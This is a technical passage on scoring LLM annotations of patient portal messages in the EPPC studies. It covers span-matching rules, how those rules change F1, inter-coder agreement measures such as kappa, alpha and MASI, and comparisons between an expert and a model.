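The Yale studies accept a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.60. Most of them also accept containment, in which all the words of one span are in the other. Take "started lisinopril on Monday" as the reference span, with several spans that a model might copy from the same sentence:

| Model's span | Jaccard overlap | Exact match | Jaccard of at least 0.60 | Containment or Jaccard |
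|---|---|---|---|---|
| started lisinopril on Monday | 4/4 = 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| lisinopril on Monday | 3/4 = 0.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| I started lisinopril on | 3/5 = 0.60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| since I started lisinopril | 2/6 = 0.33 | No | No | No |
| lisinopril | 1/4 = 0.25 | No | No | Yes |
| I've been dizzy since I started lisinopril on Monday | 4/9 = 0.44 | No | No | Yes |

Shifting a four-word span by one position leaves an overlap of exactly 0.60, which just passes. Shifting it by two leaves 0.33. Used alone, the Jaccard rule gives some odd results. It accepts "I started lisinopril on", which stops before the day, and rejects "lisinopril", which is arguably the best evidence that the patient is talking about a drug.

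A fixed threshold also penalises short spans more than long ones. A ten-word span can have two words replaced and still pass with a score of 8/12, while a one-word span fails if the model adds a neighbouring word. Half of the spans in the EPPC corpus are between two and five words long, so this affects much of the data. Counting containment as a match lets these short spans pass, but it sets no upper limit on length.

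### One span for the whole message

The lack of a limit matters if a model returns too much text. Suppose a model returns the entire message to Dr. Lee as a single span. If punctuation is ignored, that span contains all six reference spans.

If one predicted span may match any number of reference spans, a model that marks the whole message as a single span gets 100% precision, recall and F1 without locating anything. It has no false positives because its only span matches something, and no false negatives because every reference span has a match.

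One-to-one matching allows each predicted span to match only one reference span, and the reverse. The long span now counts as one true positive, and the other five reference spans are false negatives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1}{2 \times 1 + 0 + 5} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 29\%$$

Without containment, the score is zero. The message has 26 distinct words and the longest reference span has seven, so the overlap is at most 7/26, or 0.27.

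The published PVminerLLM rule permits the first of these outcomes. Fodeh and colleagues count a predicted span as correct if it aligns with "at least one" reference span, by containment in either direction or by Jaccard overlap, and they state no one-to-one limit. This is a weakness in the rule more than a reason to distrust the results. A model that returned whole messages would have almost perfect recall, whereas the prompted 70B model found only 41% of the spans. The fine-tuned models were trained on short reference spans, so they were unlikely to return long ones. Anyone applying the rule to a new system should first check the lengths of its spans.

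Repeated spans cause a similar problem. A model that returns five spans, four of them correct, has a precision of 80%. If it repeats one correct span five more times and the rule allows many-to-one matches, nine of its ten spans are correct and precision rises to 90%. Under one-to-one matching, the copies are false positives and precision falls to 40%. The EPPC-OASIS procedure avoids both results by deleting identical triplets before scoring.

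One-to-one matching needs a method for choosing pairs. A greedy method takes acceptable pairs in order, so it can use up a reference span that was the only match left for a later prediction. Maximum matching finds the largest possible number of pairs. In the EPPC-CARE study, switching between the two methods changed no score by more than 0.06 points, so either is fine for messages like these.

How the scorer treats punctuation may matter more. According to Fodeh and colleagues, the EPPC-CARE scorer ignores capitals, splits each span at its spaces and compares the resulting sets of words. If it does nothing else, "you" and "you!" are different words. If a model returns "Thank you!" when the reference has "Thank you", the two spans share only one word out of three and neither contains the other, so the match would fail even the relaxed rule. The scorer also ignores position, so the "you" in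 "Can you call me?" would match "Thank you" by containment when the scorer looks at spans alone. A scoring program can avoid both problems by removing punctuation and comparing character positions in the message.

### How much the span rule changes the score

For EPPC-CARE and EPPC-OASIS, Fodeh and colleagues rescored the same predictions under several rules. These are the average triplet micro-F1 scores across six models, all with one-to-one matching:

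| Span rule | EPPC-OASIS | EPPC-CARE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment or Jaccard of at least 0.60 | 60.41% | 63.27% | +2.86 |
| Jaccard of at least 0.50 | 56.08% | 59.48% | +3.40 |
| Jaccard of at least 0.60 | 50.76% | 53.61% | +2.84 |
| Jaccard of at least 0.70 | 45.28% | 47.85% | +2.57 |
| Exact match | 35.81% | 37.64% | +1.83 |

Removing containment lowers each system's F1 by nearly 10 points. Because the numbers of predicted and reference triplets stay the same, F1 falls in proportion to the number of matches, so about 15% of EPPC-CARE's matches depend on containment. About 60% of its matches have identical spans. In the other 40%, the model found the right behaviour but marked somewhat different words.

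EPPC-CARE scores higher than the other system under every rule and with all six models. The rescoring supports this ranking on these test messages, but the absolute scores depend heavily on the rule. For example, the claim that "the system exceeds 60%" is true only under the relaxed rule.

The PVminerLLM study also reports a sensitivity analysis, but it varies only the Jaccard threshold and keeps containment on. Containment accepts many pairs regardless of the threshold, so the analysis will tend to make the scores look more stable than they are. A better test turns containment off, as the EPPC-CARE study does.

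Scores by span length can understate a system's accuracy. EPPC-CARE's average triplet F1 is 77% for one-word spans, 45% for spans of two or three words, 46% for four to seven words and 26% for eight or more. The scorer sorted reference spans and predicted spans into these groups separately, each by its own length, and looked for matches only within a group. If the reference has three words and the model returns five, the match is not counted in either group. Weighted by the number of reference spans, the four scores average about 49%, well below the overall 63%. The scores still show that one-word spans are the easiest. These are also the only group in which EPPC-CARE does worse than EPPC-OASIS, by 1.4 points.

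### A written rule that does not fit its scores

The EPPC-CARE rescoring can be used to check the span-matching rule described in the EPPC-OASIS study. In that study, Fodeh and colleagues state that a span is correct when its Jaccard overlap with a reference span is at least 0.60, with one-to-one matching, and they do not mention containment. Under that rule, the rescoring gives EPPC-OASIS an average triplet F1 of 50.76%. The EPPC-OASIS study reports scores between 59.88% and 63.83% for its averaged versions of the same six models, with a mean of 62.0%. This mean is 11 points above the rescored figure without containment and less than 2 points above the figure with it.

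The baselines support the same conclusion. For ordinary fine-tuning, the EPPC-OASIS and EPPC-CARE studies both report a triplet F1 of 60.36% with Llama-3.1-8B and 61.71% with Qwen2.5-32B. Two different span rules would be very unlikely to produce identical results to the second decimal place. The written rule in EPPC-CARE includes containment, so the EPPC-OASIS scorer almost certainly accepted it too, although the written description in EPPC-OASIS leaves it out.

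The same omission probably occurred in the PVminerLLM study. The version that Fodeh and colleagues released in March 2026 mentions several conditions for a span match but lists only the Jaccard threshold. The journal version also lists containment. The best span F1 rose from 87.03% to 88.24% between the two versions, which is a small increase if the rule had become that much looser. The experiments also changed, so this case is less certain.

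None of this affects the ranking of methods within either study, as long as the same program scored every method. But a hospital that wrote its own scorer from the EPPC-OASIS description would score an equally good system about 10 points lower, and might reject it for that reason. For anyone reproducing the work, running the original scoring program on the new output is safer than rewriting it from the paper's description.

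These are the rules as the studies describe them:

| Study | Jaccard of at least 0.60 | Containment | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPPCMinerBen | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| PVminerLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| PVminerLLM, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| EPPC-OASIS | Yes | Not stated, probably used | Yes |
| EPPC-CARE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In EPPCMinerBen, models code one sentence at a time, with the sentences before and after it as context, and must return the shortest supporting span from that sentence. Containment scoring gives full credit for returning the whole sentence, so the reported span F1 of 83% doesn't show that the models returned the shortest span.

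### Which score to report

The right score depends on what someone wants to do with the codes.

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Does the system recognize which behaviours a message contains? | Micro-F1 for code and sub-code pairs, once per message |
| Does it find each separate instance and the words that support it? | Triplet micro-F1 with one-to-one matching |
| Are the span boundaries good enough to use without editing? | Triplet F1 with exact spans |
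| Does it cope with uncommon behaviours? | Macro-F1, with the F1 and number of examples for each label |
| Does it find one particular behaviour, such as trouble paying for care? | Precision and recall for that label |
| How often could a reviewer accept a message unchanged? | Exact-set match on triplets |

The table omits Hamming loss and plain accuracy because they add little for a label list this long. Separate scores for codes, sub-codes and spans help locate a system's errors, but they shouldn't replace a joint score when the system has to produce complete annotations.

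A validation report should give precision and recall alongside F1, because F1 can rise while one of them falls. With all six models, EPPC-CARE raised span F1 compared with ordinary fine-tuning but lowered span precision by 0.8 to 3.8 points. It found more of the reference spans but also marked more words that the coders had not. A team that plans to delete wrong annotations by hand may accept this, but one that plans to use the output directly may not.

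The report also has to explain how it scored output that the scoring program couldn't read. The EPPC-OASIS study counts such output as containing no correct annotations. If a model produces readable output for messages containing 90% of the reference annotations, and finds 80% of those annotations, its overall recall is 72%. Dropping the messages with unreadable output from the test would raise it to 80%.

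A score can be reported completely in a few sentences. For EPPC-CARE with Qwen2.5-32B, the report could read: "Triplet micro-F1 was 64.4% (precision 63.6%, recall 65.3%) on 260 messages with 1,684 reference triplets. Codes and sub-codes had to match exactly. Spans matched one-to-one by containment or a word-level Jaccard overlap of at least 0.60." Adding the macro-F1 of 52.9% and the score with exact spans would show readers how much of the micro-F1 comes from common labels and how much from lenient span boundaries.

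## Build the reference standard and measure agreement between coders

A scoring program counts a model's label as an error whenever it differs from the reference standard, even if the reference label is wrong. How often that happens depends on how the coders built the reference. One useful clue is how often two coders chose the same label before anyone resolved their disagreements.

### From a draft codebook to agreed labels

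A team usually drafts a codebook and labels some messages together, which shows where members read a definition differently. After the team revises the codebook, two coders label new messages without seeing each other's work. The team measures agreement before the coders discuss their labels, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything. An adjudicator then picks a final label for each dispute, and an auditor rereads a sample of the finished annotations.

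The audit should include labels that nobody disputed. In *The BioScope corpus*, a set of biomedical texts annotated for negation and uncertainty, the chief annotator resolved only the cases on which two student annotators disagreed and accepted the rest unchecked. If both coders of the message to Dr. Lee overlook "can't afford another visit", they have no disagreement to resolve, so the reference lacks the label and a model's correct label counts as a false positive.

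The EPPC team followed all of these steps. After the 100 shared messages, its two coders labelled 13 batches of 50. The EPPCMinerBen study by Fodeh and colleagues reports an average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.74, with 0.67 for the first batch and 0.76 for the last. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) adds that the team checked each dispute against the codebook and the rules agreed on during the first 100 messages. A senior reviewer also audited random samples, but neither paper reports how many labels the audits changed, which would have been the best evidence of how many errors the two coders shared.

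The STaR-DRO team revised its annotation manual as audits turned up new problems, and applied the revisions to "all subsequent batches". That wording leaves unclear whether anyone recoded the earlier batches. If not, the earlier and later parts of the reference standard follow slightly different rules. Heisey-Grove and colleagues also coded in batches, and their main coder recoded each batch as needed after discussion.

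The rise in kappa suggests that the EPPC coders learned something, but what they learned may not be in the codebook. Two people who discuss their disagreements after every batch also learn each other's habits, which does not help a new coder. Scoring an independent expert against the finished reference is a better test of whether the codebook contains what the coders learned.

### How Cohen's kappa works

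The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which both coders give the same label. But coders who guess will also agree sometimes, and more often when one answer is much more common than the other. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of two doctors judging whether caesarean sections were appropriate. If each says "appropriate" 80% of the time at random, they will agree on 68% of cases: 64% where both say "appropriate" and 4% where both say "not appropriate".

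Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The numerator of kappa is how much the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

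Here is an invented example in which two coders decide whether each of 100 messages contains a greeting and whether it contains a money problem:

| | Salutation | Economic stability |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders assign the label | 45 | 1 |
| Only the first coder does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second coder does | 5 | 5 |
| Neither does | 45 | 89 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
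| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

For salutations, each coder assigns the label to half of the messages, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. With raw agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. For economic stability, each coder assigns the label to 6% of messages, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and the same raw agreement is only slightly better than chance.

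The low kappa is justified here. At least one coder saw a money problem in 11 messages, but both saw it in only one. The 90% raw agreement comes almost entirely from messages in which neither coder saw a money problem.

However, kappa is also unstable for rare labels. If the second coder had noticed one more of the money problems that the first coder found, kappa would have risen from 0.11 to 0.26. The same change for salutations would have raised it only from 0.80 to 0.82. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn that kappa typically has a large standard error when some categories are much more common than others.

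*Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection* contains an extreme example of high agreement with low kappa. Reviewers checked health websites against a code of conduct. On one criterion they agreed 79.63% of the time, but kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was −0.113 because one answer was far more common than the other. Either figure alone would mislead readers, so it is best to report both, along with the counts behind them.

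### What a kappa of 0.74 covers

Cohen's kappa applies to two coders who sort the same items into mutually exclusive categories, as *A Systematic Framework for Analyzing Patient-Generated Narrative Data* explains. EPPC coding has no fixed units and allows several labels per message, so the team had to define the items to compare before calculating kappa. They could have checked whether each label appears in each message, compared the codes for each sentence, or compared codes only on spans that both coders marked. The EPPCMinerBen and STaR-DRO papers don't state which method the team used, or whether 0.74 refers to codes, sub-codes or both.

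The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose each coder marks 100 spans, 70 of the first coder's spans match 70 of the second's, and the coders give the same code to 56 of those 70, or 80%. Chance agreement would be about 23%, judging by how common the codes are in the first version of the corpus. Kappa for the matched spans is then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.23}{1 - 0.23} = 0.74$$

This calculation ignores the 30 spans that each coder marked and the other did not. If those count as disagreements, only 56 of each coder's 100 annotations match one by the other coder in both span and code. The EPPC team may well have used a stricter method, but coders can reach a kappa of 0.74 while often disagreeing about which spans to mark.

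It is also unclear how well the 0.74 figure describes the current corpus. The 13 batches and the first 100 messages make up 750 of the 752 messages in the first version. The current version has 867 messages, about 15% more, but information-giving annotations have grown from 930 to 2,270 and diagnostics annotations from 210 to 629. The 115 added messages can't account for that growth. Either the newer studies count each span separately and the older one did not, or the team re-annotated many messages. In EPPC-CARE, Fodeh and colleagues call the corpus "expanded, updated" but write that they used the EPPCMinerBen annotations without modification, which makes a change in counting more likely. If the team did re-annotate messages, 0.74 partly describes labels that the team has since replaced.

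### Measures for several labels and free spans

One solution is to calculate kappa separately for each label, with a yes-or-no decision for every message, as Heisey-Grove and colleagues did. Their main coder labelled every message and a second coder labelled a random 1,908. The researchers counted each label at most once per message and published a kappa for every label in the last batch. Three labels had poor agreement: staff refusing a request, staff recommending an appointment, and patients asking about logistics.

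The third of these matters for the team's own results. Logistics questions are one of the two labels in the information-seeking group, which was associated with larger falls in A1C. If coders mainly confused logistics with the group's other label, requests for medical guidance, the group total is still sound. If they confused it with a label outside the group, such as requests to schedule an appointment, the total is less reliable too. An overall average would have hidden the problem. The manual for GATE, a text annotation program, recommends figures for each category for the same reason.

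Another option is to compare the whole set of labels that each coder gives a message. Krippendorff's alpha can do this, because it works with any measure of distance between two annotations:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between the coders' annotations of the same message, and $D_e$ is the average distance between annotations picked at random from the whole pool. If $D_o$ is 0.20 and $D_e$ is 0.80, alpha is 0.75. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with messages that some of them skipped.

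A suitable distance for sets is MASI, short for "measuring agreement on set-valued items":

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \times M$$

$M$ is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code the other lacks, and 0 if they share no codes. Suppose one coder assigns four codes to the message to Dr. Lee: patient partnership, information giving, information giving about social determinants, and shared decision-making. A second coder who leaves out shared decision-making has three of the four, so the distance is 1 − 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.50. A third coder who replaces it with information seeking shares three of the five codes that the first and third coders used between them, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.80. MASI therefore treats a missing code as a smaller disagreement than a conflicting one. In this form, it does not account for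 spans.

For spans, researchers generally measure agreement with pairwise F1. They treat one coder's annotations as the reference and score the other coder's against them, as they would a model's. If one coder marks eight spans, the other marks six, and five match, F1 is 10/14, or 71%. F1 is the same whichever coder is the reference because, as *RLIMS-P* points out, swapping the coders only swaps precision and recall.

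Pairwise F1 doesn't require a count of the spans that neither coder marked. That is just as well, since nobody can say how many stretches of words in a message could have been spans but weren't. *F-measure* (2025) demonstrates a result from a 2005 paper by Hripcsak and Rothschild that connects F1 to kappa. If both coders mark $a$ items, only the first marks $b$, only the second marks $c$ and neither marks $d$, then

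$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}$$

As $d$ grows, the terms without it become negligible, and kappa approaches

$$\frac{2a}{2a + b + c} = F_1$$

In the economic stability example, kappa was 0.11 with 89 messages that neither coder labelled. With 900 more such messages, kappa would rise to 0.16, but F1 would stay at 0.17.

F1 does not correct for chance agreement, which matters little for spans but a lot for common labels. Two coders who each assign "salutation" to a random half of all messages would have an F1 of about 50% and a kappa of about zero. A team that uses the EPPC scheme could sensibly report message-level kappa for each label and pairwise F1 for complete triplets. That F1 would be on the same scale as the model's score if the team used the same matching rule for both.

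### Published agreement on patient messages

Agreement is highest when coders choose one broad category per message. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (Kaur, Budko and colleagues, 2025), two investigators sorted the patient messages from 85 exchanges into six categories, such as referrals and test results. Their kappa was 0.94.

A short list of categories doesn't guarantee such a result. In *Probing Patient Messages Enhanced by Natural Language Processing*, Mastorakos, Khurana and colleagues (2021) had six medical students sort messages into active symptoms, prescriptions, logistics and everything else. The students had practised on small batches and discussed their differences, but their average pairwise F1 on 200 messages was only 77%. If that is the share of messages with identical labels, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.67, given how common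 the four types were. The students had to choose the label that covered most of the message, which is probably one reason agreement wasn't higher. Dr. Lee's patient writes about a symptom and a prescription at similar length, so a coder following that rule would have to pick one almost arbitrarily.

It is harder for coders to agree on which words to mark. In *Analyzing Patient Secure Messages Using a Fast Health Care Interoperability Resources*, De, Huang and colleagues (2021) asked a linguist with clinical training and a student pharmacist to mark medical concepts in sentences from portal messages, using a scheme with 85 fine categories. Any overlap counted as a match, so "sinus headache" matched "severe sinus headache". Even so, the micro-averaged F1 in the first reported round was 67% and the macro-averaged F1 was 42%, so the coders agreed much less on rare concepts. After they discussed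 their disagreements, the figures rose to 74% and 62%, but the second round seems to have used the same sentences, so part of the gain may come from remembering the answers.

| Study | What coders chose | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | One of six categories per message | Kappa 0.94 |
| Mastorakos and colleagues | One of four types per message | Pairwise F1 77% |
| Fodeh and colleagues, EPPCMinerBen | Several codes, sub-codes and spans per message | Kappa 0.74, items not stated |
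| Heisey-Grove and colleagues | Several labels per message | Kappa for each label, poor for three |
| De and colleagues | Concepts and their spans in sentences | Pairwise F1 67% micro and 42% macro, then 74% and 62% |

The figures can't be ranked because they come from different measures and different items. Studies that use RIAS often report another measure, the correlation between two coders' counts for each category. Two coders who each count ten questions in a visit agree perfectly on this measure, even if they labelled different statements as questions.

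Merging fine labels into broader ones sometimes improves agreement, but it removes only the disagreements between the merged labels. In *Reliability and type of consumer health documents on the World Wide Web*, annotators could not distinguish "probably" from "possibly" reliable web pages. Reducing five classes to three raised one pair's kappa from 0.11 to 0.43 on the same pages. Another pair's kappa, on a different set of pages, rose only from 0.14 to 0.22.

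*Large Language Model–Assisted Annotation Framework for Cross-Platform Analysis of Online Autism Communities* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a writer's purpose can be hard to agree on, even with very few options. This matters here because most EPPC codes describe a purpose. Two coders had a kappa of 0.69 for the broad purpose of a forum post, such as seeking help or sharing, and 0.80 for its finer topic. Their raw agreement was 78% for purpose and 82% for topic. These figures don't show that fine labels are easier to agree on. Each topic belongs to only one purpose, so coders who agree on the topic must also agree on the purpose, and raw agreement can't be higher for topics if both figures cover the same posts. Most likely, the coders chose the topics after the purpose had been settled, or for only some of the posts.

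There seems to be no published agreement figure for the PVminer corpus. In *PVminer*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe calibration meetings, group discussion of difficult cases and weekly quality control, but their account of the annotation gives no kappa or F1 between coders. The version of the PVminerLLM study that Fodeh and colleagues released in March 2026 gives none either, and *PVminerLLM2* (2026) refers readers to earlier work for the details. It is also unclear whether two people labelled each message independently. Without independent labels, nobody can calculate agreement afterwards, and there is no human figure to compare with the fine-tuned model's 81% for sub-codes.

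### Why coders disagree

Two coders can disagree because one made a mistake, because the codebook is unclear, or because the message has more than one reasonable reading. A single agreement figure combines all three causes, although each needs a different remedy.

A team can estimate careless errors by having one coder label the same messages twice, some weeks apart. In *Relevance similarity*, a physician judged the relevance of the same documents twice, with a kappa of 0.88 between the two rounds. Kappas between different evaluators averaged 0.39 in one group and 0.36 in another. Evaluators' own inconsistency therefore probably explains little of the disagreement between them, although only one physician was retested and uneven categories also lowered the kappas between evaluators.

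An unclear codebook tends to produce disputes about the same point again and again. For *When Patients Cut In* (2026), two annotators judged 60 trials of a conversational AI system for patients. They disagreed on five, mostly about how strictly to apply the threshold for escalating a case. A more precise definition might have prevented most of these disputes. (With so few trials, the kappa of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.97. A batch of 50 messages could be about as imprecise if each message counts as one item, so the EPPC coders' rise from 0.67 to 0.76 might be partly luck.)

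The PVminer codebook has a similar weak point. It mentions housing under both "economic stability" and "neighbourhood and built environment", and so do the rules in the PVminerLLM prompt that are meant to tell the two apart. A coder who reads "I may lose my apartment" has to guess which code applies. Under another, much more useful rule in that prompt, a simple closing "thanks" is a sign-off and only more specific appreciation counts as gratitude, so the "Thank you!" to Dr. Lee would be a sign-off. Coding it as gratitude would also work, as long as every coder did the same. After adding such a rule, the team should recode the old messages and measure agreement on new ones.

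Some disagreements remain even with clear rules and careful coders. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* is unusual in letting raters mark a sentence as ambiguous. Two physicians and a person without medical training judged whether clinical sentences containing a negating word negated a symptom or disease. Agreement between the physicians and the non-medical rater was 87%, with a kappa of 0.745, and in 72% of the disputed sentences, one of the raters had chosen "ambiguous". "Can I take it at night instead?" may also be ambiguous, since the patient may not have distinguished between asking for permission and asking about the drug.

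### One agreed answer or several

Most teams resolve every disagreement between coders to a single answer, as the EPPC team did. This corrects slips, and the discussion often exposes gaps in the codebook. It also gives a model one target to learn from and the scoring program one answer to compare against. A researcher relating money problems to missed appointments needs to know whether each message mentions a money problem, and an unresolved disagreement is awkward to put into a regression.

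The drawback is that the finished reference does not distinguish close decisions from obvious ones. A model that gives the outvoted coder's answer gets the same penalty as one that labels a greeting as a symptom. The adjudicator's view may also prevail for reasons unrelated to the message, especially in meetings led by senior staff.

Researchers can see how much this matters if they keep the original labels. In the example of the message to Dr. Lee, the model labelled the question about the pill as information seeking, and its triplet F1 was 73%. Suppose one of the two original coders had chosen the same label and the adjudicator had recorded the case as ambiguous. If the scorer accepts either answer, the same model output has five correct triplets, none wrong and one missing, and F1 rises to 10/11, or 91%.

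Some researchers also train models to predict how coders' opinions are divided. This works best with many coders per message. Two coders can only agree or disagree, and a disagreement could reflect real ambiguity or one coder's mistake. With more coders, a statistical model can estimate how reliable each one is and how likely each label is to be right. But specialist coders are expensive, and rare sub-codes may have only a handful of messages to learn from.

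With two coders, it is probably best to adjudicate disagreements and keep both original sets of labels. The adjudicator can record whether each disagreement came from a slip, a missing rule or a real ambiguity. The main score should use the adjudicated label, because accepting alternatives can only raise a score and it is tempting to accept too many. A second score can count either coder's label as correct, but only in cases the adjudicator marked as ambiguous before seeing any model's output. If the two scores are close, ambiguity explains few of the model's errors. If they are far apart, the team should look at the ambiguous cases before training the model further.

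## Measure how closely an independent expert matches the reference standard

An expert's score helps put a model's triplet F1 of 64% in context, because people may not come close to a perfect score either. To measure this expert benchmark, a team can ask an expert to code the same messages alone, then score the expert's work by the same rules as the model's. The Yale group has measured it for EPPC coding with one expert.

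### The EPPC-CARE expert study

Fodeh and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the 260 they had kept out of training. An expert from the research team coded them with the EPPC codebook, without seeing the reference standard. The researchers then compared the expert's annotations, the reference annotations and the output of EPPC-CARE, run with Qwen2.5-32B. These are the F1 scores for each pair:

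| What must match | Expert and reference | Model and reference | Model and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 87.25% | 85.82% | 85.98% |
| Sub-code | 74.13% | 78.23% | 72.69% |
| Code and sub-code | 71.74% | 75.29% | 69.83% |
| Span | 89.12% | 88.73% | 89.31% |
| Triplet | 62.66% | 66.18% | 59.37% |

The model was closer to the reference on sub-codes and triplets, and the expert was slightly closer on codes and spans, but all five differences could be due to chance. The model had the higher triplet F1 in 44 messages and the expert in 36, with 20 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 43% of the time.

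The study shows that the model's 64% on the full test set is not far below what a person achieves. The expert scored 74% on sub-codes for these messages, and so would have failed a requirement of 80%, the sub-code accuracy discussed earlier.

The expert and the reference mostly disagreed about labels, not about which words to mark. Both F1 calculations use the same numbers of annotations, so the drop from 89% for spans to 63% for triplets means the expert gave the reference's code and sub-code to about 70% of the matched spans. The model did so for about 75% of its matched spans.

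The last column of the table is mild evidence that the low scores aren't due to a faulty reference. If the reference were full of errors that the expert and the model both avoided, those two would agree with each other more than either agreed with the reference. On triplets they agree with each other less, at 59%. The evidence is only mild because a model trained on faulty annotations learns many of their faults.

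### Why a higher score need not mean better coding

One expert is a small sample. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, seven people marked simple noun phrases in the same 100 sentences, and their F scores against one reference ranged from 84% to 93%. A system with a score of 88% would have ranked above two of them and below the other five. EPPC coding leaves more room for judgment, so experts could well differ more. Fodeh and colleagues acknowledge that one expert can't show the full range of variation among experts, and that all the messages came from a single health system.

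The expert also belonged to the team that made the reference. Someone who has heard colleagues discuss difficult messages may know conventions that the codebook leaves out, so an outsider might score lower. The study does not report whether the expert helped write the codebook or annotate the corpus.

The model had a different advantage because its training set, 607 messages with 3,832 reference triplets, was large enough for it to learn many of the team's habits. Suppose the team always coded a closing "Thank you" as gratitude, while the expert read it as a sign-off. The model would match the reference on every such message and the expert would not, although neither reading is better. The model's lead of 3.5 points on triplets amounts to about 23 matches among the roughly 650 triplets in 100 messages, so one such convention affecting a quarter of messages would account for the whole lead.

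Something similar seems to have happened with recordings of electrical activity in the brain. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that models sorting recordings into normal and abnormal exceeded the usual agreement between raters on a collection labelled by one team. Its explanation is that a model can learn to copy that team's judgment. On another collection, where the researchers expected the usual limit to apply, the models only approached the top of the 82–88% range earlier studies reported for human raters.

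A model can therefore score higher than the expert without being more correct. The model's score is still the relevant one for a hospital that wants more annotations in the Yale team's style, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model correctly identifies what patients mean.

### Is agreement between people a ceiling?

Many researchers assume that a model can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. If this were true, a model that reached the level of human agreement couldn't improve any further.

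A simple calculation shows why it is false. Suppose two coders decide whether each message mentions a money problem, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

A perfect model agrees with each coder whenever that coder is right, which is 90% of the time. More generally, a model that is right with probability $m$, and whose errors are also independent, agrees with each coder at a rate of

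$$0.9m + 0.1(1-m) = 0.1 + 0.8m$$

This exceeds 82% when $m$ exceeds 90%, so in this example any model more accurate than the coders will agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

The result changes if the coders tend to make the same mistakes. Let $s$ be the share of messages on which both are wrong. Each coder is then wrong alone on $0.1 - s$ of the messages, so they agree on $1 - 2(0.1 - s) = 0.8 + 2s$ of them.

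| Messages on which both coders are wrong | Agreement between coders | Agreement of a perfect model with each coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 8% | 96% | 90% |
| 10% (all errors shared) | 100% | 90% |

When more than half of each coder's errors are shared, a perfect model agrees with the coders less than they agree with each other. An imperfect model can also score higher than a perfect one. In the 5% row, a model that makes only the shared errors is right 95% of the time and agrees with each coder 95% of the time, while a perfect model agrees with each coder only 90% of the time. Shared errors are quite plausible in EPPC coding, because two coders who discuss every batch can settle on the same misreading.

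*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used simulated annotators to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can score. Each annotator assigned a yes-or-no label with a probability that depended on one feature of the item. The study trained a model on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator, and tested it on 100 items that both had labelled. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The annotators sometimes chose the less likely label for an item, which the model never did.

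The model's advantage grew when the annotators had different thresholds for saying yes, because it learned a compromise between them. It shrank when Richie and colleagues hid from the model a second feature that the annotators used. When that feature mattered enough and the annotators were consistent and had the same threshold, they agreed with each other more than the model agreed with them. Among the 27 settings in which the model always chose the more likely label, it agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 26. Because the researchers chose the settings, that count doesn't show how often real models exceed human agreement, but one such case is enough to refute the claim that human agreement is a strict ceiling. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems exceeding human agreement.

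Information the model doesn't see could matter for portal messages too. The original EPPC coders annotated whole threads, while EPPC-CARE receives one message and its direction. If an earlier message shows that "yes, let's do that" approves a change of drug, people who read the thread have an advantage over the model.

The real limit on accuracy is how predictable the reference labels are. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that when label certainty falls to 60%, any classifier, human or machine, has an expected accuracy of about 60% and almost no chance of exceeding 80% on 100 or more samples. In the study's data, models that did much worse than people when labels were certain outscored them when labels were uncertain.

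The expert and EPPC-CARE may also have similar scores partly because the reference labels are uncertain, even if their skill differs. Suppose 30% of the labels could have gone either way, and every coder matches half of those. A coder who is right on 95% of the clear labels scores 81.5%, and one who is right on 85% scores 74.5%. The gap narrows from 10 points to 7, and more ambiguity would narrow it further.

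### Compare the model and the person with the same labels

Comparing a model's agreement with an adjudicated reference to the agreement between two individual coders is also misleading. Suppose two coders are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and an adjudicator resolves all their disputes correctly. The reference is then right 99% of the time, and a third coder of the same quality matches it 89% of the time. A model that matches it 85% of the time appears to beat the two coders, who agree with each other 82% of the time, but it does worse than the third coder.

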